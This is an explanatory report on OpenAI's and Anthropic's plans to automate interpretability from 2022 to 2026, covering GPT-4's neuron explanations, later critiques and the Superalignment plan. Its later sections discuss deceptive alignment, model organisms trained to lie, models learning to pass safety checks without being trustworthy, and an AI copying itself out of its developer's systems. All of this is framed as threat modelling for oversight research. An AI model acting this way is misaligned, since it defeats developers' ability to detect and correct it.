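# Frontier labs' plans to automate interpretability, 2022 to 2026: what was promised and what was delivered

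## What the labs said they would automate, and by when

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse engineer neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes this as turning what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. Since 2022 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have said publicly that AI systems should take over much of this work, a practice researchers call automated interpretability. Some of the statements included a deadline, and one included a promise of computing power.

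Such research is needed because nobody writes the rules by which a language model summarises a contract or answers a question. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's point that developers grow these systems more than they build them. Developers choose an architecture, the data and a training method, and training then sets billions of numbers. Looking at those numbers does not show how they produce a particular answer.

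### Too many parts to read by hand

The smallest part that interpretability researchers usually study is the neuron, a single unit inside the model. For each piece of text the model processes, a neuron produces a number called its activation. The neuron multiplies this number by a list of numbers that is the same for every text, then adds the result to a running state that later layers use (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). To work out by hand what a neuron does, a researcher gathers passages that produce large activations, reads them and guesses what they have in common.

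Inspecting neurons by hand is feasible for one neuron, but OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) says the approach "doesn't scale well" to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even GPT-2, the small 2019 model studied in the paper, has 307,200 neurons. At ten minutes a neuron, one person working full time would need about 25 years to inspect them all. Qwen3-8B, a small model by more recent standards, has 442,368 neurons (36 layers of 12,288), according to the online catalogue *Neuron Persona Library*.

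Many neurons also seemed to have no single function. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can store only two concepts if each concept gets its own neuron. But the two activations together define a point on a plane, and a plane has room for three directions 120 degrees apart. If each concept gets one of these directions, all three fit, but neither neuron represents a single concept, and the concepts interfere somewhat when two of them occur together.

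A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for one recognisable concept. Features are easier to read than neurons that mix several concepts, but there are far more of them. Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thought even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more. Labelling 30 million features at one minute each would take one person about 250 working years, so Anthropic had an AI system write the labels.

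Labels also don't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. According to Amodei, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". A circuit is a group of neurons or features that carries out a step like this, along with the connections between them. By April 2025, Anthropic's researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, in models they expected to contain millions.

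The Dallas question also shows the difference between black-box and white-box methods. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) uses this distinction to explain the current work of Anthropic's team. A black-box method relies on the model's outputs and its written reasoning. Someone who sees only the word "Austin" cannot tell whether the model first identified Texas or had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. A white-box method inspects the activations, so a researcher can check whether the "Texas" feature was active between the question and the answer. The difference matters most where a model might be deceiving its developers. Amodei compares relying on outputs in that case to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

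In autumn 2026 several researchers disputed the view that neurons are too tangled to interpret. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's neuron-explaining project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its classic examples. The OpenAI project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

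The case for automation holds whether or not this is right. If it is, researchers may have less untangling to do than they feared, but they still have just as much to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the number of active neurons still rose. Cammarata's own programme calls for experiments "at agentic scale", meaning by large numbers of AI agents.

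### OpenAI's three pillars

OpenAI proposed using models to help people judge other models' work before the idea had much to do with interpretability. In August 2022, its *Our approach to alignment research* described three "pillars" for alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions and values. One was to train models on human feedback, as OpenAI already did with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. That method assumes that people can judge a model's work, but they may not be able to when the task is as hard as finding every flaw in a large codebase. Another pillar was therefore to train models to help people judge. In one experiment, people found 50% more flaws in summaries, on average, when they had model-written criticisms.

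The third pillar was to train AI systems to do alignment research. OpenAI admitted that nobody had a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable models became, and that finding one was probably very hard. Its more modest aim was to build a system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people can. Such a system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and OpenAI expected a narrow system to be easier to align than a general one. Much of the research consists of text and code, which language models already handle. People would move from producing research to reviewing it, until models did almost all of the intellectual work.

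The plan depends on the premise that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". OpenAI stated this as a belief and offered little argument for it. The premise holds up fairly well for small interpretability claims. If an AI system writes that a neuron responds to French place names, anyone can collect new passages and check whether the neuron activates as predicted. The premise looks much weaker for a verdict on a whole model, because a reviewer who reads "no hidden problems found" has no comparable way to check for a problem that the search missed.

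OpenAI acknowledged that an AI assistant might amplify subtle errors or biases in the evaluations it helps with, and that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use before alignment is solved. Jan Leike, who wrote the statement with two others, had raised a related worry that March in a post called *An MVP for alignment*. In a passage quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, he granted that a system similar to the one he wanted might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment.

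The 2022 statement mentions interpretability mainly as an area where OpenAI was "currently underinvested". In May 2023 OpenAI presented its method for having GPT-4 explain neurons as part of the third pillar. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) included automated interpretability among the checks on a planned "automated alignment researcher", an AI system of roughly human ability that would work on aligning its far more capable successors. Automated interpretability would search for "problematic internals" to help establish whether that researcher could be trusted.

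### Four kinds of statement

Not all of these announcements were promises, so a fair assessment depends on what each lab said.

Some of the labs' goals are long-run aspirations. Amodei uses that phrase for a "brain scan" of a finished model, a checkup with a high probability of exposing a wide range of problems, from lying to weaknesses that attackers could exploit. An aspiration has no deadline, but it can fail if the lab gives it up or if evidence accumulates that it is unachievable. Either may take many years to become clear.

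A research goal is more concrete, because it describes work that a team is doing or plans to do. In May 2023, OpenAI said it wanted to "eventually" find and explain entire circuits automatically. OpenAI gave no date, so the test is whether the work continued and whether the resulting method does what the lab described. A lab that stops before reaching that point has missed its goal, even if it had good reasons to stop.

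Most of the labs' dated targets are too imprecise to test strictly when the deadline arrives. Amodei's goal for 2027 is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", but he gave no error rate for "reliably" and no list of problems against which to measure "most". OpenAI's four-year goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, was somewhat more precise. OpenAI specified in a footnote that a solution must include evidence that convinces the machine learning and safety community, but not how much of that community it must convince.

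Labs can also withdraw a target before it falls due. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a set of public goals that the company calls a "forcing function" for its own staff, warns that the goals may change, but the company commits to trying not to weaken them merely because it cannot carry them out. This distinction is sensible and applies equally to other labs. A lab that drops a target because the work proved too hard has missed it, even though dropping one after learning something better would only be a change of plan. Outsiders will often have to rely on the lab's own account of why it dropped a target.

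OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. The pledge covered all work on aligning superintelligence and did not specify a share for interpretability. Keeping it required OpenAI to give the researchers that computing power, regardless of whether their research succeeded.

| Date | Who made the statement | Aim | Deadline | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
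| August 2022 | OpenAI | Train AI systems to do almost all the intellectual labour of alignment research | None | Research goal |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Find and explain whole circuits automatically | None ("eventually") | Research goal |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after deployment | None ("eventually") | Long-run aspiration |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment, using an automated alignment researcher | Four years | Dated target |
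| July 2023 | OpenAI | Give 20% of the computing power secured to date to that problem | Over four years | Pledge of resources |
| April 2025 | Amodei, for Anthropic | Interpretability that reliably detects most model problems | "By 2027" | Dated target |
| April 2025 | Amodei, as a personal bet | An "MRI for AI" that diagnoses problems in even very advanced models | Five to ten years | Long-run aspiration with a forecast |
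| February 2026 | Anthropic's *Previous goals* | Interpretability that adds "meaningful signal" to alignment assessments, beyond what behavioural tests give | 1 October 2026 | Dated target |

Leike, by then co-leader of OpenAI's new team, confirmed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that four years meant mid-2027. Amodei's two claims of April 2025 differ in that the 2027 goal is Anthropic's, while the bet is his own estimate, based on the field's trajectory at the time. The bet runs to somewhere between 2030 and 2035. The two claims are easiest to reconcile if the 2027 goal is a milestone toward the full "MRI". The alignment assessments in the last row are investigations, usually before release, of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic expressed only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability part of the goal in that row.

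The deadlines were also for results, and neither company named a year by which AI systems would be doing its interpretability research. OpenAI's four years applied to solving superintelligence alignment, with automated interpretability as one of several tools. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was working on ways to automate the search for circuits but gave no date. A lab could therefore automate nearly everything its interpretability researchers do and still miss its target, or, at least in principle, meet the target while doing much of the work by hand.

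Google DeepMind, the other large lab with a well-known interpretability team, has no row in the table. The team explains its change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). It wants its work to pay off within about ten years and especially values results within two to five, in case artificial general intelligence arrives that soon. The team uses these time frames to choose projects and gives no target date. The paper discusses automation as a recent development, and counts among the field's partial successes that some investigations have become systematic enough for AI agents to carry out.

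## Explaining single neurons with GPT-4

OpenAI started by automating the inspection of single neurons. In May 2023 it published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and a score for each explanation. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and did most of the scoring. According to OpenAI's list of contributions, Cammarata had the idea and showed that a simple version worked, and William Saunders designed the scoring.

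### Explain, simulate, score

The method needs a record of what each neuron does. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, it then picked the five excerpts with the highest activations.

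GPT-4 received those excerpts as a list, with each token next to its activation, and wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron seemed to respond to. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* gives the example of a neuron that responds to references to movies, characters and entertainment.

A phrase like this can sound right and still be wrong, and 307,200 of them were too many to check by hand. OpenAI therefore used a separate call to GPT-4 as a "simulator". The simulator saw the explanation and some text, but no activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction is an average weighted by the simulator's probabilities, as Choi, Huang and colleagues explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), which built on the method. If the simulator gives a 50% chance to 6 and a 50% chance to 8, the simulated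 activation is 7.

The explanation score is the correlation between the simulated and the real activations. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

The table shows the activations of an invented neuron on a six-token sentence, and the activations a simulator might predict from two different explanations. The neuron responds strongly to French cities and more weakly to days of the week.

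| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "French place names" | Simulated from "days of the week" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| beat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunday | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| night | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations and the simulated ones for "French place names" both average 3. Subtracting 3 from every number and multiplying the two differences for each token gives six products that add up to 72. The squared differences add up to 62 for the real activations and 108 for the simulated ones, and the square root of 62 × 108 is about 81.8. The score is 72 divided by 81.8, or 0.88. The same calculation gives "days of the week" a score of 0.14.

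OpenAI treated 0.8 as the threshold for an explanation that accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The explanation "French place names" passes that threshold even though it misses "Sunday" completely. Doubling every simulated value would also leave the score unchanged, because the score measures the pattern of activity and not its size.

The method scores each explanation on ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Most neurons are rarely active, so random excerpts alone would often give the simulator almost no activity to predict. If all ten excerpts activated the neuron strongly, an explanation as broad as "nouns" would never lose points for the nouns that leave the neuron inactive.

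OpenAI had a stricter test as well, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 is running and measures how much the model's predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − (change when simulated activations replace the real ones) / (change when the neuron's average activation replaces them)

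OpenAI calculated this change as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over tokens and texts. A score of 1 means that GPT-2 makes exactly the same next-token predictions with the simulated activations as with the real ones, while 0 means that the explanation is no more useful than a constant value. This test takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

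### Most explanations scored poorly

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, only 0.6% of all the neurons. Choi and colleagues give OpenAI's average score as 0.151, about the same as the wrong explanation's score in the example above. OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 had failed to explain many of the interesting neurons.

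A neuron's score may be low because the neuron has no simple function, because the explainer missed the function, or because the simulator failed to apply a good explanation. There is evidence for all three causes. People hired by OpenAI wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so the explainer caused part of the shortfall. Atkinson and Feucht report that the simulator also fell short of human performance, although it improved with size. To check the score itself, OpenAI confirmed that people preferred higher-scoring explanations.

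OpenAI's main argument for the method was that it "scales with the pace of AI development", since better models would write better explanations. Average scores rose with the explainer's capability, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. But scores fell sharply as the model under study grew, and they were lower in a model's later layers. OpenAI suggested that the later layers of larger models might be harder to explain. This was the most worrying result for a company that hoped eventually to interpret its largest models, because a stronger explainer helps only if it improves faster than its subject becomes harder to explain.

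Explanations also improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. OpenAI also got neurons that were easier to explain by training models with different activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its activation. That result suggests that interpretability depends partly on ordinary design choices.

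The largest improvement came from explaining directions in a layer's activations instead of single neurons. OpenAI started with random directions, then alternated between having GPT-4 explain each direction and adjusting the direction to fit the explanation better. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison somewhat favors the directions, since the procedure tuned them to raise the same score that OpenAI reported. Even so, the gap gave researchers a reason to look for better units than neurons, as they soon did with sparse autoencoders.

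Lee and colleagues reran the method on a sample of GPT-2 XL neurons, with GPT-4 as the explainer but a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5. Random neurons scored 0.12 on average. Neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data averaged only 0.23, probably partly because of the weaker simulator and because some of the original scores were high by chance. But five of the researchers rated GPT-4's explanations for neurons from this higher-scoring group 4.4 out of 5 on average. They judged each explanation against a display of the neuron's activations, and an explanation can fit that display well without allowing anyone to predict the neuron's activity on new text.

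### The limits OpenAI named

OpenAI acknowledged that each explanation described which text activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does. A neuron that activates on full stops might cause the model to capitalise the next word, or it might track the number of sentences, and the same explanation would fit both. The method also did not examine what causes a neuron to activate, so even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation that might not hold on unfamiliar text.

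Explanations were also limited to short phrases, but some neurons might respond to many distinct concepts, and others to a single concept that people have no word for. Cost was a problem too. Lee and colleagues measured the average explanation prompt at 2,338 tokens, so explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL once would take about 720 million tokens of GPT-4 input, before any scoring.

A less technical difficulty is whether developers can trust the explainer. OpenAI eventually wanted to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during evaluation and pursues other goals after deployment. In 2023 it used a strong model to explain a much weaker one. Applying the method to its strongest models would require either an explainer of similar strength, which might also be deceptive, or a weaker one that people had reason to trust. According to The Decoder, OpenAI hoped that small, trustworthy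 models would be good enough for a full audit, or that researchers would at least learn enough from them to design better ones.

OpenAI wanted models to explain whole circuits and to "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses", as a human interpretability researcher does. But in the 2023 work, except in the revision experiments, GPT-4 looked at one set of excerpts, made one guess and could not run experiments.

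### Testing the best explanations

In September 2023 Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had the top explanations, with scores of at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else.

To look for cases where the neuron should activate but doesn't, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. To look for activity that the explanation doesn't cover, they searched a large body of text for phrases that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

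When an explanation predicted that a neuron would be active, it was right 64% of the time (precision), and the explanations predicted only 50% of the cases in which a neuron was active (recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with neurons at random. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

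The test counted any activation above zero, which probably made recall look worse than it would with a higher threshold. The low threshold can't explain the low precision, because it makes a predicted activation more likely to count as correct, and more than a third of the predictions still failed.

OpenAI's scores missed these errors because five random excerpts rarely include text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but if 1% of excerpts mention 2001, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the five will. Among the 300 neurons, OpenAI's score was almost uncorrelated with F1 (−0.1). However, all 300 had high scores, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

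Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a set of neurons represents the year, giving those neurons the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such swaps on several tasks, including unit conversion, verb tenses and naming capitals, each time choosing the neurons whose explanations best matched the relevant concept. On most tasks, the swaps worked no better than swaps of randomly chosen neurons. The explanations gave an advantage only for numbers, and it was modest.

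A simple statistical baseline did far better. It selected neurons whose activations rose and fell with the relevant words, and the top 20% in the first layer accounted for 80% of that layer's effect. This matters for the choice of unit because it means GPT-2 did have neurons that represented the concepts, but GPT-4's explanations had failed to identify them. The effect still required hundreds of neurons at a time, and the researchers found no single neuron that could change the answer on its own in any task.

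The explanations were also ambiguous. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Huang and colleagues thought the explanations might be better written in a programming language. Code would remove the ambiguity, but it would also remove the method's main attraction, that anyone can read the results.

### Better explainers

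Two years of progress on explanation came largely from outside OpenAI. In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations.

Choi and colleagues' most effective change was to have the explainer guess many times and keep the highest-scoring description. For one neuron, four of five sampled descriptions were vague, such as technical terms or official documentation, and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The other, which named word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. Simulating every guess with a large model would have been too expensive, so they trained a small model to do it. They also trained the explainer on the winning descriptions, after which it needed fewer guesses to do equally well.

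They also changed the prompt, showing the explainer ordinary text with the important tokens marked, instead of OpenAI's long list of tokens and numbers. Lee and colleagues had already found that simpler prompts like this raised GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons from 0.10 to as much as 0.12 and used less than half as many tokens. The format made no significant difference when GPT-4 was the explainer.

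On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the machine wrote 25. Because the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with one that had not. The averages fell to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the expert. By this measure, at least, automated explanation had gone from worse than people in 2023 to slightly better than one expert in 2024.

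The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, one person would need about 14 working years to cover the model once.

The two projects studied different models, used different text and scored explanations differently, so the rise from 0.151 to 0.61 does not mean that explanations improved fourfold. Choi and colleagues got scores above 0.151 even when they used OpenAI's prompt format. They scored explanations mostly on strongly activating text (20 such excerpts and five random ones), so the weakness Huang and colleagues identified remains. In practice, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

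Other researchers worked on the experimental goals OpenAI had listed. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system from a team led by MIT researchers, which uses a version of GPT-4 to study neurons in image models. MAIA can generate a picture, edit it, check how the neuron responds and plan another test. On artificial neurons with known functions, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people.

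### The return to neurons in 2026

By then many researchers had moved from neurons to features. In 2024 Paulo, Mallen and colleagues concluded in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that the features found by sparse autoencoders were "much more interpretable than neurons", even when the team kept only the strongest neuron activations in each layer. The work of autumn 2026 challenged that consensus.

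Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B found one main function in roughly 90% of cases and two related functions in about 7%, leaving 2–4% unexplained. Cammarata argues that neurons that look muddled started with a single idea and expanded from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it mixed unrelated things.

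As Cammarata acknowledges, these figures depend heavily on what counts as one function and how weak an activation still counts. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The 90% is also not directly comparable to the 1.7% from 2023. The 2023 project judged neurons by GPT-4's explanations, so a neuron could score poorly because GPT-4 failed to explain it. The later figure is an estimate of whether a neuron's activity is coherent.

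In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions again. They used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write the descriptions, which is close to what OpenAI said in 2023 it ultimately wanted models to do. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, a measure loosely similar to OpenAI's ablation score. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

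This is much better evidence than a high correlation, because the ablation result shows that the descriptions capture something the model uses. But it applies only to strong activations. The 95% figure also comes from a comparison with random text, where near misses are rare, so it provides little evidence about the kind of error Huang and colleagues found.

Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are the ones that matter. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts, the blocks of neurons it chooses among for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai points out that the 92.2% figure excludes an additional block that is always active. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

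Another objection concerns the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but argues that researchers originally turned to interpretability to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that holds on typical text may fail in those situations. OpenAI gave the same warning about its own explanations in 2023, and better average scores don't show that the problem has been solved.

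At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons by the meaning of what each one adds to the model's running state, rather than by the text that activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. The texts that activate it look unrelated, but in both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description produced with Transluce's method doesn't mention John.

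That example is the full-stop problem OpenAI described in 2023, and the neuron's contribution resolves it. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, much as Huang and colleagues had found, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In their second paper, they found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

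Other work supports using neurons as the unit of analysis, but doesn't show that each has one meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from neurons need no more parts than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models may crowd many concepts into the state passed between layers, where space is scarce, but not into the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Neurons might therefore mix fewer concepts than people thought.

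These results make OpenAI's choice to explain single neurons look more reasonable. It now seems likely that much of the problem in 2023 was asking a weak explainer to describe only what activates a neuron, although the low scores looked at the time like evidence that neurons were the wrong thing to explain. It is hard to say how much this lowered GPT-2's scores, because the main 2026 measurements come from newer models with a different kind of neuron, and OpenAI had already seen that the activation function affects scores. Even the best of the 2023 explanations were still wrong too often to rely on. Cammarata's 90% figure still needs an independent test, and inneratom-ai announced a labelling study for that purpose in late November 2026.

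## OpenAI's Superalignment team: the plan, the compute pledge and what followed

In July 2023, two months after publishing GPT-4's mostly poor explanations of GPT-2's neurons, OpenAI made automated interpretability part of a much larger plan. It formed a new team, Superalignment, around its existing alignment researchers. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. It started with about 20 people, and Leike told AXRP that it would probably stay below a hundred because he expected AI systems to supply most of the extra labour, eventually doing the work of millions of people.

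### How the plan was supposed to work

The plan centred on the automated alignment researcher. Leike expected it to take over the team's work one kind of task at a time, from running experiments to judging the results and choosing what to try next. He wanted it to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks, because the work left to people limits how much the team can produce. If people must still do 1% of the work, the team can produce at most about 100 times as much as before.

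In *Jan Leike on OpenAI's massive push to make superintelligence safe* (2023), an interview with Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours, Leike said that models able to do machine learning research would arrive whether or not OpenAI built them. He saw his team's job as making such a model trustworthy enough to use, not making it good at research. An untrustworthy model might write a persuasive paper for an alignment technique that would actually give later AI systems more power, and reviewers might miss the flaw. Leike also said he did not know how to align a superintelligence. He thought people only had to align the next generation of models, which could then help align the generation after that.

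OpenAI needed a way to train the automated researcher on work that people can't judge reliably. One approach was scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. OpenAI had already tried this with model-written criticisms of summaries. Leike's way to check whether such a critic was leaving things out was to plant a flaw in an answer and train a copy of the model to tell the flawed version from the original. If the copy recognises the flaw far more often than the critic mentions it, the model can detect problems that the critic doesn't report. Another approach was to train a model on problems easy enough for people to judge and study whether it behaves as intended on harder ones.

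OpenAI would then validate the trained model with automated searches for problematic behaviour and problematic internals. Leike wanted to keep these checks out of training. If training rewards a model for passing a check, the model may learn to pass it without becoming trustworthy, and the check stops being independent evidence.

Finally, OpenAI would test the whole process on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned, which researchers call model organisms. Leike wanted these models to lie consistently but have harmless goals, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing. The team could then measure how much training and help a model needed to get past the checks. Leike ruled out training a model to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, because it might succeed.

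### What automated interpretability had to deliver

The search for problematic internals had to help distinguish a model that is really trying to do good alignment research from a deceptively aligned one that might behave identically.

Leike wanted such a search to work at the level of single neurons, so that it didn't miss anything, and to cover the whole model, because all of a model's parts work together. Existing techniques mostly did one or the other. He saw automation as the way to do both, because once researchers had worked out how to do a detailed analysis, an AI system could repeat it everywhere in the model.

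Leike acknowledged that this was far off and that interpretability had no "slam dunk" results on language models yet. As an example of such a result, he suggested examining a reward model (a model that scores another model's outputs during training) at the scale of GPT-4 and learning something new about what it rewards. He also said single neurons were not quite the right thing to explain, and thought finding a better unit might be much harder than scaling up the analysis.

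He also wanted causal tests. If a neuron seemed to respond to Canada, for example, researchers would have to write new text about Canada and about similar subjects, then check that only the text about Canada activated the neuron. OpenAI's best explanations did poorly when Huang and colleagues ran a similar test that September.

The plan did not depend entirely on interpretability, which Leike called "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He saw a good chance of solving alignment from behaviour alone. He may be right, but behavioural checks are weakest against a model that deceives consistently, as the model organisms were meant to. Interpretability was the check best suited to this worst case.

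Leike divided the four years into stages. He wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would align the automated researcher, leaving mostly engineering to do, and to have the researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. A working automated researcher would not have been enough for success in mid-2027, which meant having the technical means to align a system vastly smarter than humans to a given set of human values. The schedule assumed that models would become capable enough to do alignment research, and GPT-4 had not been much use for it. If capable models arrived and the team still missed its goal, Leike said, "we have to tell the public".

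### Twenty per cent of what?

Leike described the team's main bet as turning compute into alignment. Automated interpretability suited that bet because an AI system can keep examining neurons for as long as someone pays for the compute, and an automated researcher would suit it even better.

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. According to Leike, "secured to date" covered all the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and everything it had on order. He thought the pledge might exceed all other investment in alignment combined.

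OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow with later purchases. If it had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 by 2027, the pledged 20 units would be only 2% of the 2027 total. Press coverage did not always make this clear. The South China Morning Post reported a pledge of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases.

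Even the team was unsure how much computing it would get each year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source as saying that OpenAI never specified whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. The team would get four times as much computing under the first reading as under the second.

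OpenAI also did not reserve the compute for the new team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could arguably count their work toward the 20%. Because there was no agreed rate and no single recipient, outsiders could not check in any given year whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge.

### What the team produced

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., December 2023), examined whether people could supervise models smarter than themselves. No such models were available, so the team had a weak model supervise a strong one.

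They first trained a small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. Next, they trained a much stronger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their main measure was the share of the gap between the weak model and this ceiling that the strong model recovered:

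performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the strong model trained on weak labels gets 75%, the strong model has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised it. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to encourage confident predictions. Their explanation is that a strong model already knows much of what it needs for the task, so the supervisor only has to bring that knowledge out.

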